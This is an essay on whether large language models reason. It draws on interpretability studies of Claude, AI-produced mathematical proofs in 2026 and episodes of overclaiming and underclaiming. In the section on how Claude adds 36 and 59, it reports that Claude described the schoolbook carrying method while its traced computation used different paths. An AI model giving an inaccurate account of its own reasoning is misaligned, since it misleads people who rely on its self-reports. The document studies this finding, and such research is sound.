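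Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or it could have first worked out that the state is Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas features inside the model with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using Texas as an intermediate step. But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps, so both those who think models reason and those who think they memorise can find the mechanism they expected.

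The team also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The team had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line, because an LLM writes one token at a time. The second line ended in "rabbit", but when the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude instead wrote a line whose earlier words led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the team activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

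So "it only predicts the next word" poorly describes what happens inside Claude, at least in these poems. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are "undoubtedly a biased sample". The examples show that Claude sometimes plans ahead, but not that it usually does.

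A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), has more systematic tests. It looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the team found the pattern of activations that, on average across 1,000 varied texts, makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They then looked for these patterns while the model was doing something else.

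Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" without writing "spider". The pattern for "spider" was active in the middle layers, and when researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacements at random. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

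Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number. If the pattern for "spider" instead contained a trace of "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns a workspace because many different processes can use the same pattern. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 kinds of question, including some about months, animals or numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for a shared workspace is much stronger for some concepts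 than for others.

Their experiment with a Spanish passage shows again why reading the activations isn't enough. The pattern for "Spanish" was active whether Claude was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage or checking for a sentence in another language. After the team swapped it for the "French" pattern, Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. A researcher who only read the activations would have thought the pattern mattered equally in all four tasks.

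The team also removed Sonnet 4.5's ten most active patterns at each token, across a range of layers, and tested the model on 14 tasks. It did about as well as before at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, but worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising and two-step questions. On school mathematics problems, its score fell much less when it could write out its working, which fits the idea that a chain of thought stores intermediate results. Anthropic's public summary says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which overstates these results.

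Anthropic also published invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download, so the evidence doesn't come only from a company studying its own models. He finds the evidence for an internal working memory overwhelming, but isn't convinced of every detail and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

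These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that an LLM always goes straight from familiar wording to a stored answer. They are less of a problem for the view that it retrieves one fact and uses it to retrieve another, which fairly describes the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arithmetic is harder to describe this way. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in successively later layers, in the order the calculation requires.

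### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

A network can also predict very well without learning the principle that researchers hoped to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues examined a network trained on the movements of planets. Anyone who knows Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation can work out orbits, even in a planetary system that nobody has observed.

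The network predicted orbits accurately. The team then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of information, on the principle that a network's predictions about unseen cases reveal what it has learned. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions should have tended towards the correct forces, but they didn't. When the team searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law.

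This shows that a network can make accurate predictions without learning the rule behind the data, but it doesn't show that the network can't reason. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, compares such a network to Johannes Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits before Newton explained them. Kepler could clearly reason, even though he didn't have Newton's explanation. The follow-up also says that it was unclear why the network failed.

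The result may differ from the Othello one because the tasks differ. A network probably couldn't choose legal Othello moves so reliably without keeping track of the discs, but it can predict a planet's next position from the last few without calculating any force. If so, we should expect a network to learn a principle when its training task is very hard without it, but not when an easier method works. The easier method is less useful for learning related tasks, though. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on this kind of test also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same principle.

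### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths that together gave 95. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The method works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit leaves only one possible answer. For example, if the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 92, the answer must be 95, because 95 is 3 away and 85 is 7 away. The model doesn't have to carry a digit.

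When the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two paths, so the explanation was false. Lindsey and colleagues think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process in training.

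Someone who doubts that Claude reasons can cite nearly all of these findings as evidence. The last-digit path relies on a memorised table, the other path produces a rough estimate, and Claude's explanation describes a textbook method it hadn't used. On this view, Claude has learned a few tricks that happen to work for two-digit sums.

Someone who thinks Claude reasons can reply that it split 36 + 59 into parts, solved them and combined the results, rather than simply recalling a stored answer. Most people have memorised the one-digit addition table too. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who wrote another of the invited responses, compare Claude's false explanation with people's mistaken accounts of their own thinking. They say people can observe their thinking mainly when it is slow and goes step by step.

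The best evidence for this side is that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign, where a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not help. One example was a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Another example was a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end.

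Gilestro lists objections to "how rather than what" among the warning signs of his mimicry trap, but he accepts that a particular objection of this kind can be valid. Claude doesn't add the way people do, but that is a poor reason to deny it credit. A better reason would be that its method might not work for much longer numbers. Carrying works for numbers of any length, because each column needs only the one-digit addition table and perhaps a carried 1. Claude's method would need an estimate accurate to about one part in a billion to add two ten-digit numbers.

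Researchers can therefore test the objection. If Claude has only these two paths and can't write out its working, its accuracy should fall sharply as the numbers get longer. If it stays accurate, it must have some other method for longer numbers, and researchers would have to trace that method before calling it a trick.

### Which mechanism would count?

Even if both camps agreed on every detail of how Claude adds, they could still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes the neuroscientist David Marr's view that we should explain any system that processes information on three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. A person who carries digits and a model that estimates solve the same problem by different procedures. Looking inside a model can reveal its procedure, but researchers still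 have to decide which procedures count as reasoning.

A simple criterion for reasoning might be that the system works out an intermediate result, a later step uses it, and changing it changes the answer accordingly. Claude met this criterion in the examples with Texas and the spider. A pocket calculator also meets it when working out 17 × 43 − 58, because it gets 731 before it subtracts. Anyone who doesn't want to say that a calculator reasons needs a stricter criterion.

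Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose criteria for understanding rather than reasoning. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding by what has formed inside the network:

- **Conceptual understanding:** a feature unites the different forms in which one thing appears.
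- **State-of-the-world understanding:** connections between features represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keep up with changes.
- **Principled understanding:** a compact mechanism connects many facts that the network would otherwise have to memorise.

Their main example of a concept is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. It could also affect what Claude wrote. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

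The feature for adding 6 and 9 does fairly well on the same tests. It was active in very different kinds of text, and replacing it changed the predicted year. Its specificity is less clear, since Lindsey and colleagues say only that there was "often" a reason to expect a 5 when it was active. The *Polymer* example also fits the second kind of understanding, because Claude combined the sum with features representing when the journal began.

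Principled understanding is the doubtful kind. Beckmann and Queloz cite the example of "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts to get new ones right, usually while becoming simpler inside. Claude's last-digit path needs at most 100 entries to cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But the estimating path needs stored entries of its own, and the carrying rule would be more compact than the two paths together. Two researchers could agree about every feature and still disagree about whether to call Claude's method a principle or a set of heuristics.

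Beckmann and Queloz expect mixed cases like this. They argue that LLMs use sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude ones, often in parallel, and that researchers should ask which mechanisms handle a particular task rather than whether LLMs in general understand. This is a sensible way to study Claude's addition, but it won't persuade those who accept Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, because on that definition no arrangement of features learned from text alone would amount to understanding.

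The criteria help explain why a calculator deserves less credit than Claude. A calculator has a compact mechanism for adding, but it has no concept of addition that covers both a sum typed on a keypad and the working out of a publication date. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model must work out that it should add, and what to add, before the addition features can operate. They leave how it does this to future research.

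## Do new proofs and discoveries settle the question?

In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues proposed proving new theorems as a test of understanding, which LLMs could not yet pass. By late 2026, LLMs had produced or helped produce proofs about several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but researchers still disagreed about whether the models reason.

A new proof answers the most common objection to a high test score. If nobody had solved the problem, the model can't have copied the solution from its training data. The model is also unlikely to have guessed the solution, because one false step can ruin a proof, whereas guessing earns a quarter of the marks on a test with four options per question. In the invented example, Researcher B was unimpressed by a pass because the web was full of similar problems. B could hardly make the same objection about a problem that specialists had failed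 to solve for decades.

Other explanations are still possible. The model may have combined known methods in a fairly routine way, or tried so many ideas that one worked. Software that rejects wrong answers, or people who steer the model, may have done the hard part. Or a solution may already have existed in a paper that most people had overlooked. In October 2025, OpenAI staff had to withdraw a claim about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős for this reason.

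### Pairs of points one unit apart

The clearest case so far is another of Erdős's problems. In 1946 he asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

You can do better by shrinking the grid. On a grid with a spacing of 1, a point far from the edge has 12 others exactly 5 units away. Four lie straight along the grid lines, and the other eight are 3 units away in one direction and 4 in the other (3² + 4² = 5²). If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Erdős used distances that occur in more ways to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of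 pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had proved him wrong. For some fixed number δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, there is an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that 0.014 works. Nobody knows the true maximum.

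The proof starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Number theorists also study more complicated number systems. Each has a degree, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to write down one of its numbers. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one such system and take more and more points from it. The model instead kept the limit on the size of the points fixed, moved through an infinite sequence of systems of increasing degree, and projected the points onto the plane.

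In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Sawin explains why people were likely to miss this. The natural extension gives Erdős's bound again whichever system you choose, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine co-authors, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found it "very scary" because it often doesn't work out.

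The nine mathematicians understood the proof well enough to publish a shorter and somewhat more general version. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the original, says he soon convinced himself that it was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Both this version and a second, independent Lean version take two older theorems as given.

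The model seems to have had little help. According to Alon and colleagues, it generated the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. OpenAI says it was a general-purpose model, with no special training for mathematics and no surrounding software to search through proof strategies. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that humans don't use Lean when they reason, and implied that the model hadn't either. Outsiders can't verify the company's account because they can't run the model.

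OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems and announced a success. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has presented a wrong proof as correct. Failures on other problems wouldn't make this proof less impressive, any more than a mathematician's failures do. But if a model presents 100 proofs as correct and people have to find the one that is, they supply some of the judgement we normally expect from someone who reasons.

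### How surprising was the idea?

Alon and colleagues write that the argument relies crucially on ideas that may, at least in retrospect, be attributed to earlier mathematicians. The literature already contained the infinite sequences of number systems that the model needed, in a stronger form than it used. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. He says that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant number theory. Wood thinks experts like her co-authors would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

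Arul Shankar was more impressed. He saw from the chain of thought that the model went quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly attempts at a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

Before this proof, Quattrociocchi and colleagues had argued that AI solutions to Erdős problems mainly reflected rapid search and recombination of existing techniques, and that some of the problems were open only because they were obscure. The point about obscurity doesn't apply to the unit distance problem. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month earlier, partly to answer people who thought that Erdős's problems were all trivial.

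The point about recombination fits better, but it also fits most human mathematics. To use it against the model, a critic has to separate routine combinations from inventive ones. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, suggests a rough way to do this by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample" and the second "try other number systems". If the hints are written as a string of k ones and zeros, there are 2ᵏ possible strings, so a solver can find a short one by trial and error. A ten-digit string takes at most 1,024 attempts, while a 50-digit string could take about a million billion.

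Gowers, who stresses that he is "speculating wildly", guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of hints. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, how few different distances n points can have, would have needed a longer series because it introduced several surprising ideas. If he is right, the model may have succeeded partly through broad knowledge and patience.

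But Gowers's measure assumes that the hints go to an expert. Most people could read both hints above and still not find the proof, because they couldn't do the mathematics in between. A short series of hints would therefore suggest that the model didn't need a large creative step, but not that it found the proof without reasoning.

Another system provides some evidence that a long search could find the idea. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem after OpenAI's announcement, without internet access. Software passed partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next, and over 15 rounds the system arrived at the same central construction. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and Gowers's first hint would have been valuable if any of that knowledge had reached the system.

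### Large-scale search

Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao had earlier used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 mathematical problems. Their program searched for candidate solutions and scored them automatically. This works well for a question such as how to place 100 points so that as many pairs as possible are one unit apart, because a computer can count those pairs in any arrangement. The program can keep the best candidates, alter them and try again without having to explain why one arrangement is better than another.

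A good score from such a search is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than the unit distance proof. The proof established a claim about infinitely many values of n, which scoring any number of arrangements could not have done.

OpenAI's next famous result combined a proof with search on a huge scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that a fluid starting at rest can blow up if a smooth outside force acts on it, which is one of the versions of the problem the institute's rules allow.

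The successful attempt used about 10,000 agents, copies of an unreleased model that could run code and message each other. They reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

People also steered the work. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the OpenAI team moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. The team later used Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. In *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, Port says that the mathematicians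 coordinated the process but didn't shape its content as experts. Still, deciding which ideas deserve more effort is part of research.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If a dense page takes 1,000 tokens, that is nearly 800,000 times as much text as the 166-page paper contains. Even at that scale, blind search would have been hopeless, because just ten options at each of 30 steps give 10³⁰ possible routes. The agents must have had some way to tell promising ideas from bad ones, and calling the process "search" doesn't settle whether that was reasoning. Chess computers that search millions of positions can judge them with simple rules, such as counting pieces, but nobody has a rule like that for a half-finished proof about fluids.

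It is also less clear how new the problem was to the system. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The two had solved a related problem with AI assistance. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that their work then led OpenAI to concentrate on the version with an outside force.

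Buckmaster and Alpöge had also kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI also said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. If that is right, the result is independent of their drafts. But the episode shows a weakness in the argument from novelty, because unpublished work can still reach a model.

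### Proofs that nobody has fully read

OpenAI released a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, which is good evidence that the theorem is true but is less useful for checking the 166-page written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. For example, the written proof states an estimate that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker one that uses five. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

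They also show how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but Astra used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Astra did some mathematics to repair the argument, which supports crediting it with reasoning. But anyone who took the Lean check as proof that the original argument was sound would have been wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's response that its models may have found two distinct proofs of the Navier–Stokes result.

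On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes result. Later that month it said a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. He had worked on the proof with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits he doesn't fully understand the result.

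The table gives the state of checking in late November 2026.

| Result | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | May | Mathematicians have understood and simplified the proof. Two Lean versions rely on the same two older theorems. |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the written one. The Clay institute says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is taking its time over a review. |
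| 722 manuscripts | October | Many have Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | October | Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accept the Lean proof. The 1,147-page written proof remains private. |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | The organisations behind Lean and its shared library have certified the statement and the proof. No person has read all of it. |
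| Navier–Stokes, without an outside force | November | Buckmaster and Alpöge have not released a data file that others need for a full check. |

The Clay Institute will consider awarding a prize only once a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, a UA.News article relaying a BBC report, says the September Navier–Stokes proof has not yet been verified as confidently as the Riemann one.

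The later problems are more famous than the unit distance problem, but for now their solutions are weaker evidence about how inventive the models are. Mathematicians can't estimate how many hints a proof needs until they understand it. In NPR's report, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the Navier–Stokes paper "is not written for humans". Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof.

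The 722 manuscripts could also be good evidence of how reliable the model is, not only of what it can do at its best. To judge its reliability, outsiders would need to know how many problems it attempted and how many of its claimed proofs were wrong.

### A disputed enzyme

Discoveries outside mathematics are harder to assess. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

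Both statements can be true, since "helped" can mean anything from tidying a table to having the main idea. The dispute is over how much Claude contributed. The discovery was new to the world, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the scientists may already have told Claude the key findings. A record of what the group told Claude and what Claude then added would be much more informative. Researchers could also give the same model only the published literature, then add the group's findings one at a time and see when it reached the same conclusion. If it did so only after being given the central finding, most of the credit would belong to the Copenhagen group.

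### Reasoning in mathematics and beyond it

People who credit LLMs with reasoning can now apply Chen and colleagues' argument from behaviour to new proofs that experts find sound. A long proof works only if each part follows from what came before, so a system that keeps producing correct ones must be able to track what follows from what. On this view, "reasoning" means sustained success on new problems, and a critic who calls each success recombination would have to say the same about most mathematicians' work. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

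A sceptic can accept all these proofs and still deny that they show a general ability. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval, helped by training in fields where a computer can check the answers. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean to reject a plausible mistake. Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which works through complex statistical associations that nobody can spell out. She wants a system to be right for the right reason, so that people can trust it when they can't easily check its answers.

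The comparison with AlphaFold is only partly convincing, because AlphaFold outputs a protein's shape, whereas a proof is a series of steps that each follow from earlier ones. It is hard to see how a model could produce the unit distance proof without doing something that deserves to be called mathematical reasoning, unless reasoning is defined to require a particular inner process. But the sceptic is right that the proof is weak evidence about reasoning in medicine or history. The view that LLMs reason in mathematics is consistent with the view that nobody has yet shown how far the ability extends.

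Success in fields without automatic checking would support the view that AI systems reason, especially if the model also recognised when it didn't have an answer. New theories would support it too. Litt notes that many mathematicians work on long research programmes rather than single problems, and that AI had so far had minimal impact on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry. The sceptics' case would be stronger if progress stayed within fields where computers can check answers, or if much weaker models did nearly as well with the same search and checking software.

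The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, would be a particularly good test. It requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's existence proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished that proof by the 1990s. He believes there is no comparable work to build on for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved it soon, with a proof that people could follow, recombination of known methods would be a much less convincing explanation.

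## What do researchers risk by claiming too much or too little?

Witten took a small risk when he guessed that a solution to the mass gap was far off, because a model could soon find one. Others have made much bolder claims about what AI systems can or can't do, and some have suffered for it.

The most famous case is about sentience rather than reasoning, but it shows how much someone can lose after making a claim about a machine's mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a self-aware person, and published an account of his conversations with it. Google put him on paid leave in June and dismissed him in July. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to South China Morning Post's *Google fires engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot was sentient*, but it gave a different reason for dismissing him.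 Washington Examiner's *Google fires software engineer who claimed LaMDA AI chatbot is sentient* quotes a statement in which a spokesperson said Lemoine had persistently violated employment and data security policies. An engineer who shared his belief but kept the conversations private might have kept the job, so we can't tell how much the claim itself contributed to his dismissal.

The episode also affected researchers who had never made such a claim. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, writes that friends and family began asking him whether a language model could have a mind, although he had not met anyone in the field who thought current models were sentient. He adds that arguments about understanding often turn into arguments about consciousness. Someone who said in 2022 that an LLM understood a sentence could therefore expect some listeners to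 think they were calling it sentient, as Lemoine had.

### A perfect score on MIT coursework

In June 2023, 15 researchers, most of them at MIT, posted the preprint *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023). They collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science, and reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, got a perfect score on a test set of 288 questions without images.

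GPT-4 first answered each question without help. The team then had GPT-4 compare its answer with the official solution and grade it from 0 to 5. If the answer got less than full marks, GPT-4 tried again with the three most similar questions and their solutions in the prompt. For later attempts, the team asked it to work step by step, to criticise its own answer, or to answer as a named expert would. By the end, GPT-4 had full marks on every question.

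A procedure like this can give a high score to a model that knows very little. Suppose the grader wrongly gives full marks to one wrong answer in five. A model that is always wrong would then score 20% on its first attempt. If each attempt has the same independent chance of being wrongly passed, the model would score 67% within five attempts, because a question that has passed once is never graded again.

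Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the preprint on 16 June, as it was spreading on Twitter. They say in *What follows is a critical analysis* that they doubted the method within an hour and the data within two. They found that some of the similar questions in the prompts practically gave away the answer, and compared GPT-4 to a student who sees the answers just before a test. Analytics India Magazine reports that other questions were incomplete. No model could have answered these correctly, so GPT-4's perfect score must be wrong.

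The students then ran the questions again without examples in the prompt and had people grade the answers. Of the first 96, about 58% were right and 32% wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly right. This preliminary count isn't directly comparable with the preprint's 100%, which allowed several attempts, but it is a much more believable estimate of what GPT-4 could do on its first try.

Zhang and colleagues withdrew the preprint on 24 June, citing a lack of permission to release the data rather than the students' criticisms. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023), which summarises a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education, says that some of the co-authors hadn't expected the preprint to go online. Armando Solar-Lezama, one of the MIT professors among them, said that instructors had not given permission to use their course materials, although his co-author Iddo Drori had assured him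 that they had. Several of the other co-authors were undergraduates, whose names were now on a widely mocked paper. The three critics asked readers to blame the supervisors rather than the undergraduates.

An MIT committee has since reported that AI can produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. This is a much weaker result than a perfect score, because a credible response may still be wrong. But anyone who took the preprint's failure as proof that AI was far from able to handle MIT coursework was also mistaken.

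Kambhampati complained to Quanta Magazine that many people in AI are willing to claim an ability early because the claim may eventually come true. "That's not science. That is investment," he said. The MIT preprint illustrates why he is right. Improvements in later models did not make its evidence any stronger, and a reader who believed it in 2023 would have trusted GPT-4 with work that it often got wrong.

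### Ten problems that were already solved

The October 2025 claim about Erdős problems began with an accurate post. eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports that on 12 October Bubeck called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and said it had "solved" one of the problems by realising that somebody else had solved it 20 years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, followed up with ten more problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

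The post was wrong to call the problems "previously unsolved", though "found" can mean either working out a proof or coming across one in a library. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed.

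Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta made a pun about OpenAI falling for its own product. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder also criticised Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had done.

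Weil's post was still drawing ridicule seven months later, when OpenAI announced its unit distance proof. TechCrunch recalled the post and described how it had gone wrong, in a report quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. This time OpenAI had given several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, as Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) notes. Bloom was one of the nine who wrote about the proof, and his approval helped OpenAI much more than another enthusiastic post from its own staff would have.

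Some of OpenAI's critics also claimed too much in October. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that GPT-5 had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bubeck had said in his first post that the solution was 20 years old. People describing the model's work made the false claim, so it was good evidence that OpenAI was careless but poor evidence about GPT-5's ability. Olson nevertheless took it as a sign that the company's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier".

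In February 2026, Weil told an audience that AI might fit the next 25 years of science into five (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). He pointed to several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 had helped solve in January, and whose solutions Terence Tao had verified. The Decoder had described him as humbler after the October mistake, but he was evidently still willing to make a bold claim.

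### The case against underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University who later joined Anthropic, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers also mislead people by exaggerating how badly AI systems do. He thought many of his colleagues did this with good intentions, because they were tired of hype.

One of his examples involves a sound experiment from 2017, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers cited this result as if it described the systems then in use, although newer ones, starting with BERT, were much harder to fool in this way.

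Bowman worried that this would make warnings about real harms less credible. Suppose a critic tells a company that software for screening job applications doesn't understand anything and is useless. The company tries it, finds that it picks out qualified people quite well, and stops listening. If the critic also had good evidence that the software was biased against women, the company is less likely to take that evidence seriously. Bowman also worried that people who think AI can do very little won't prepare for what it may do later.

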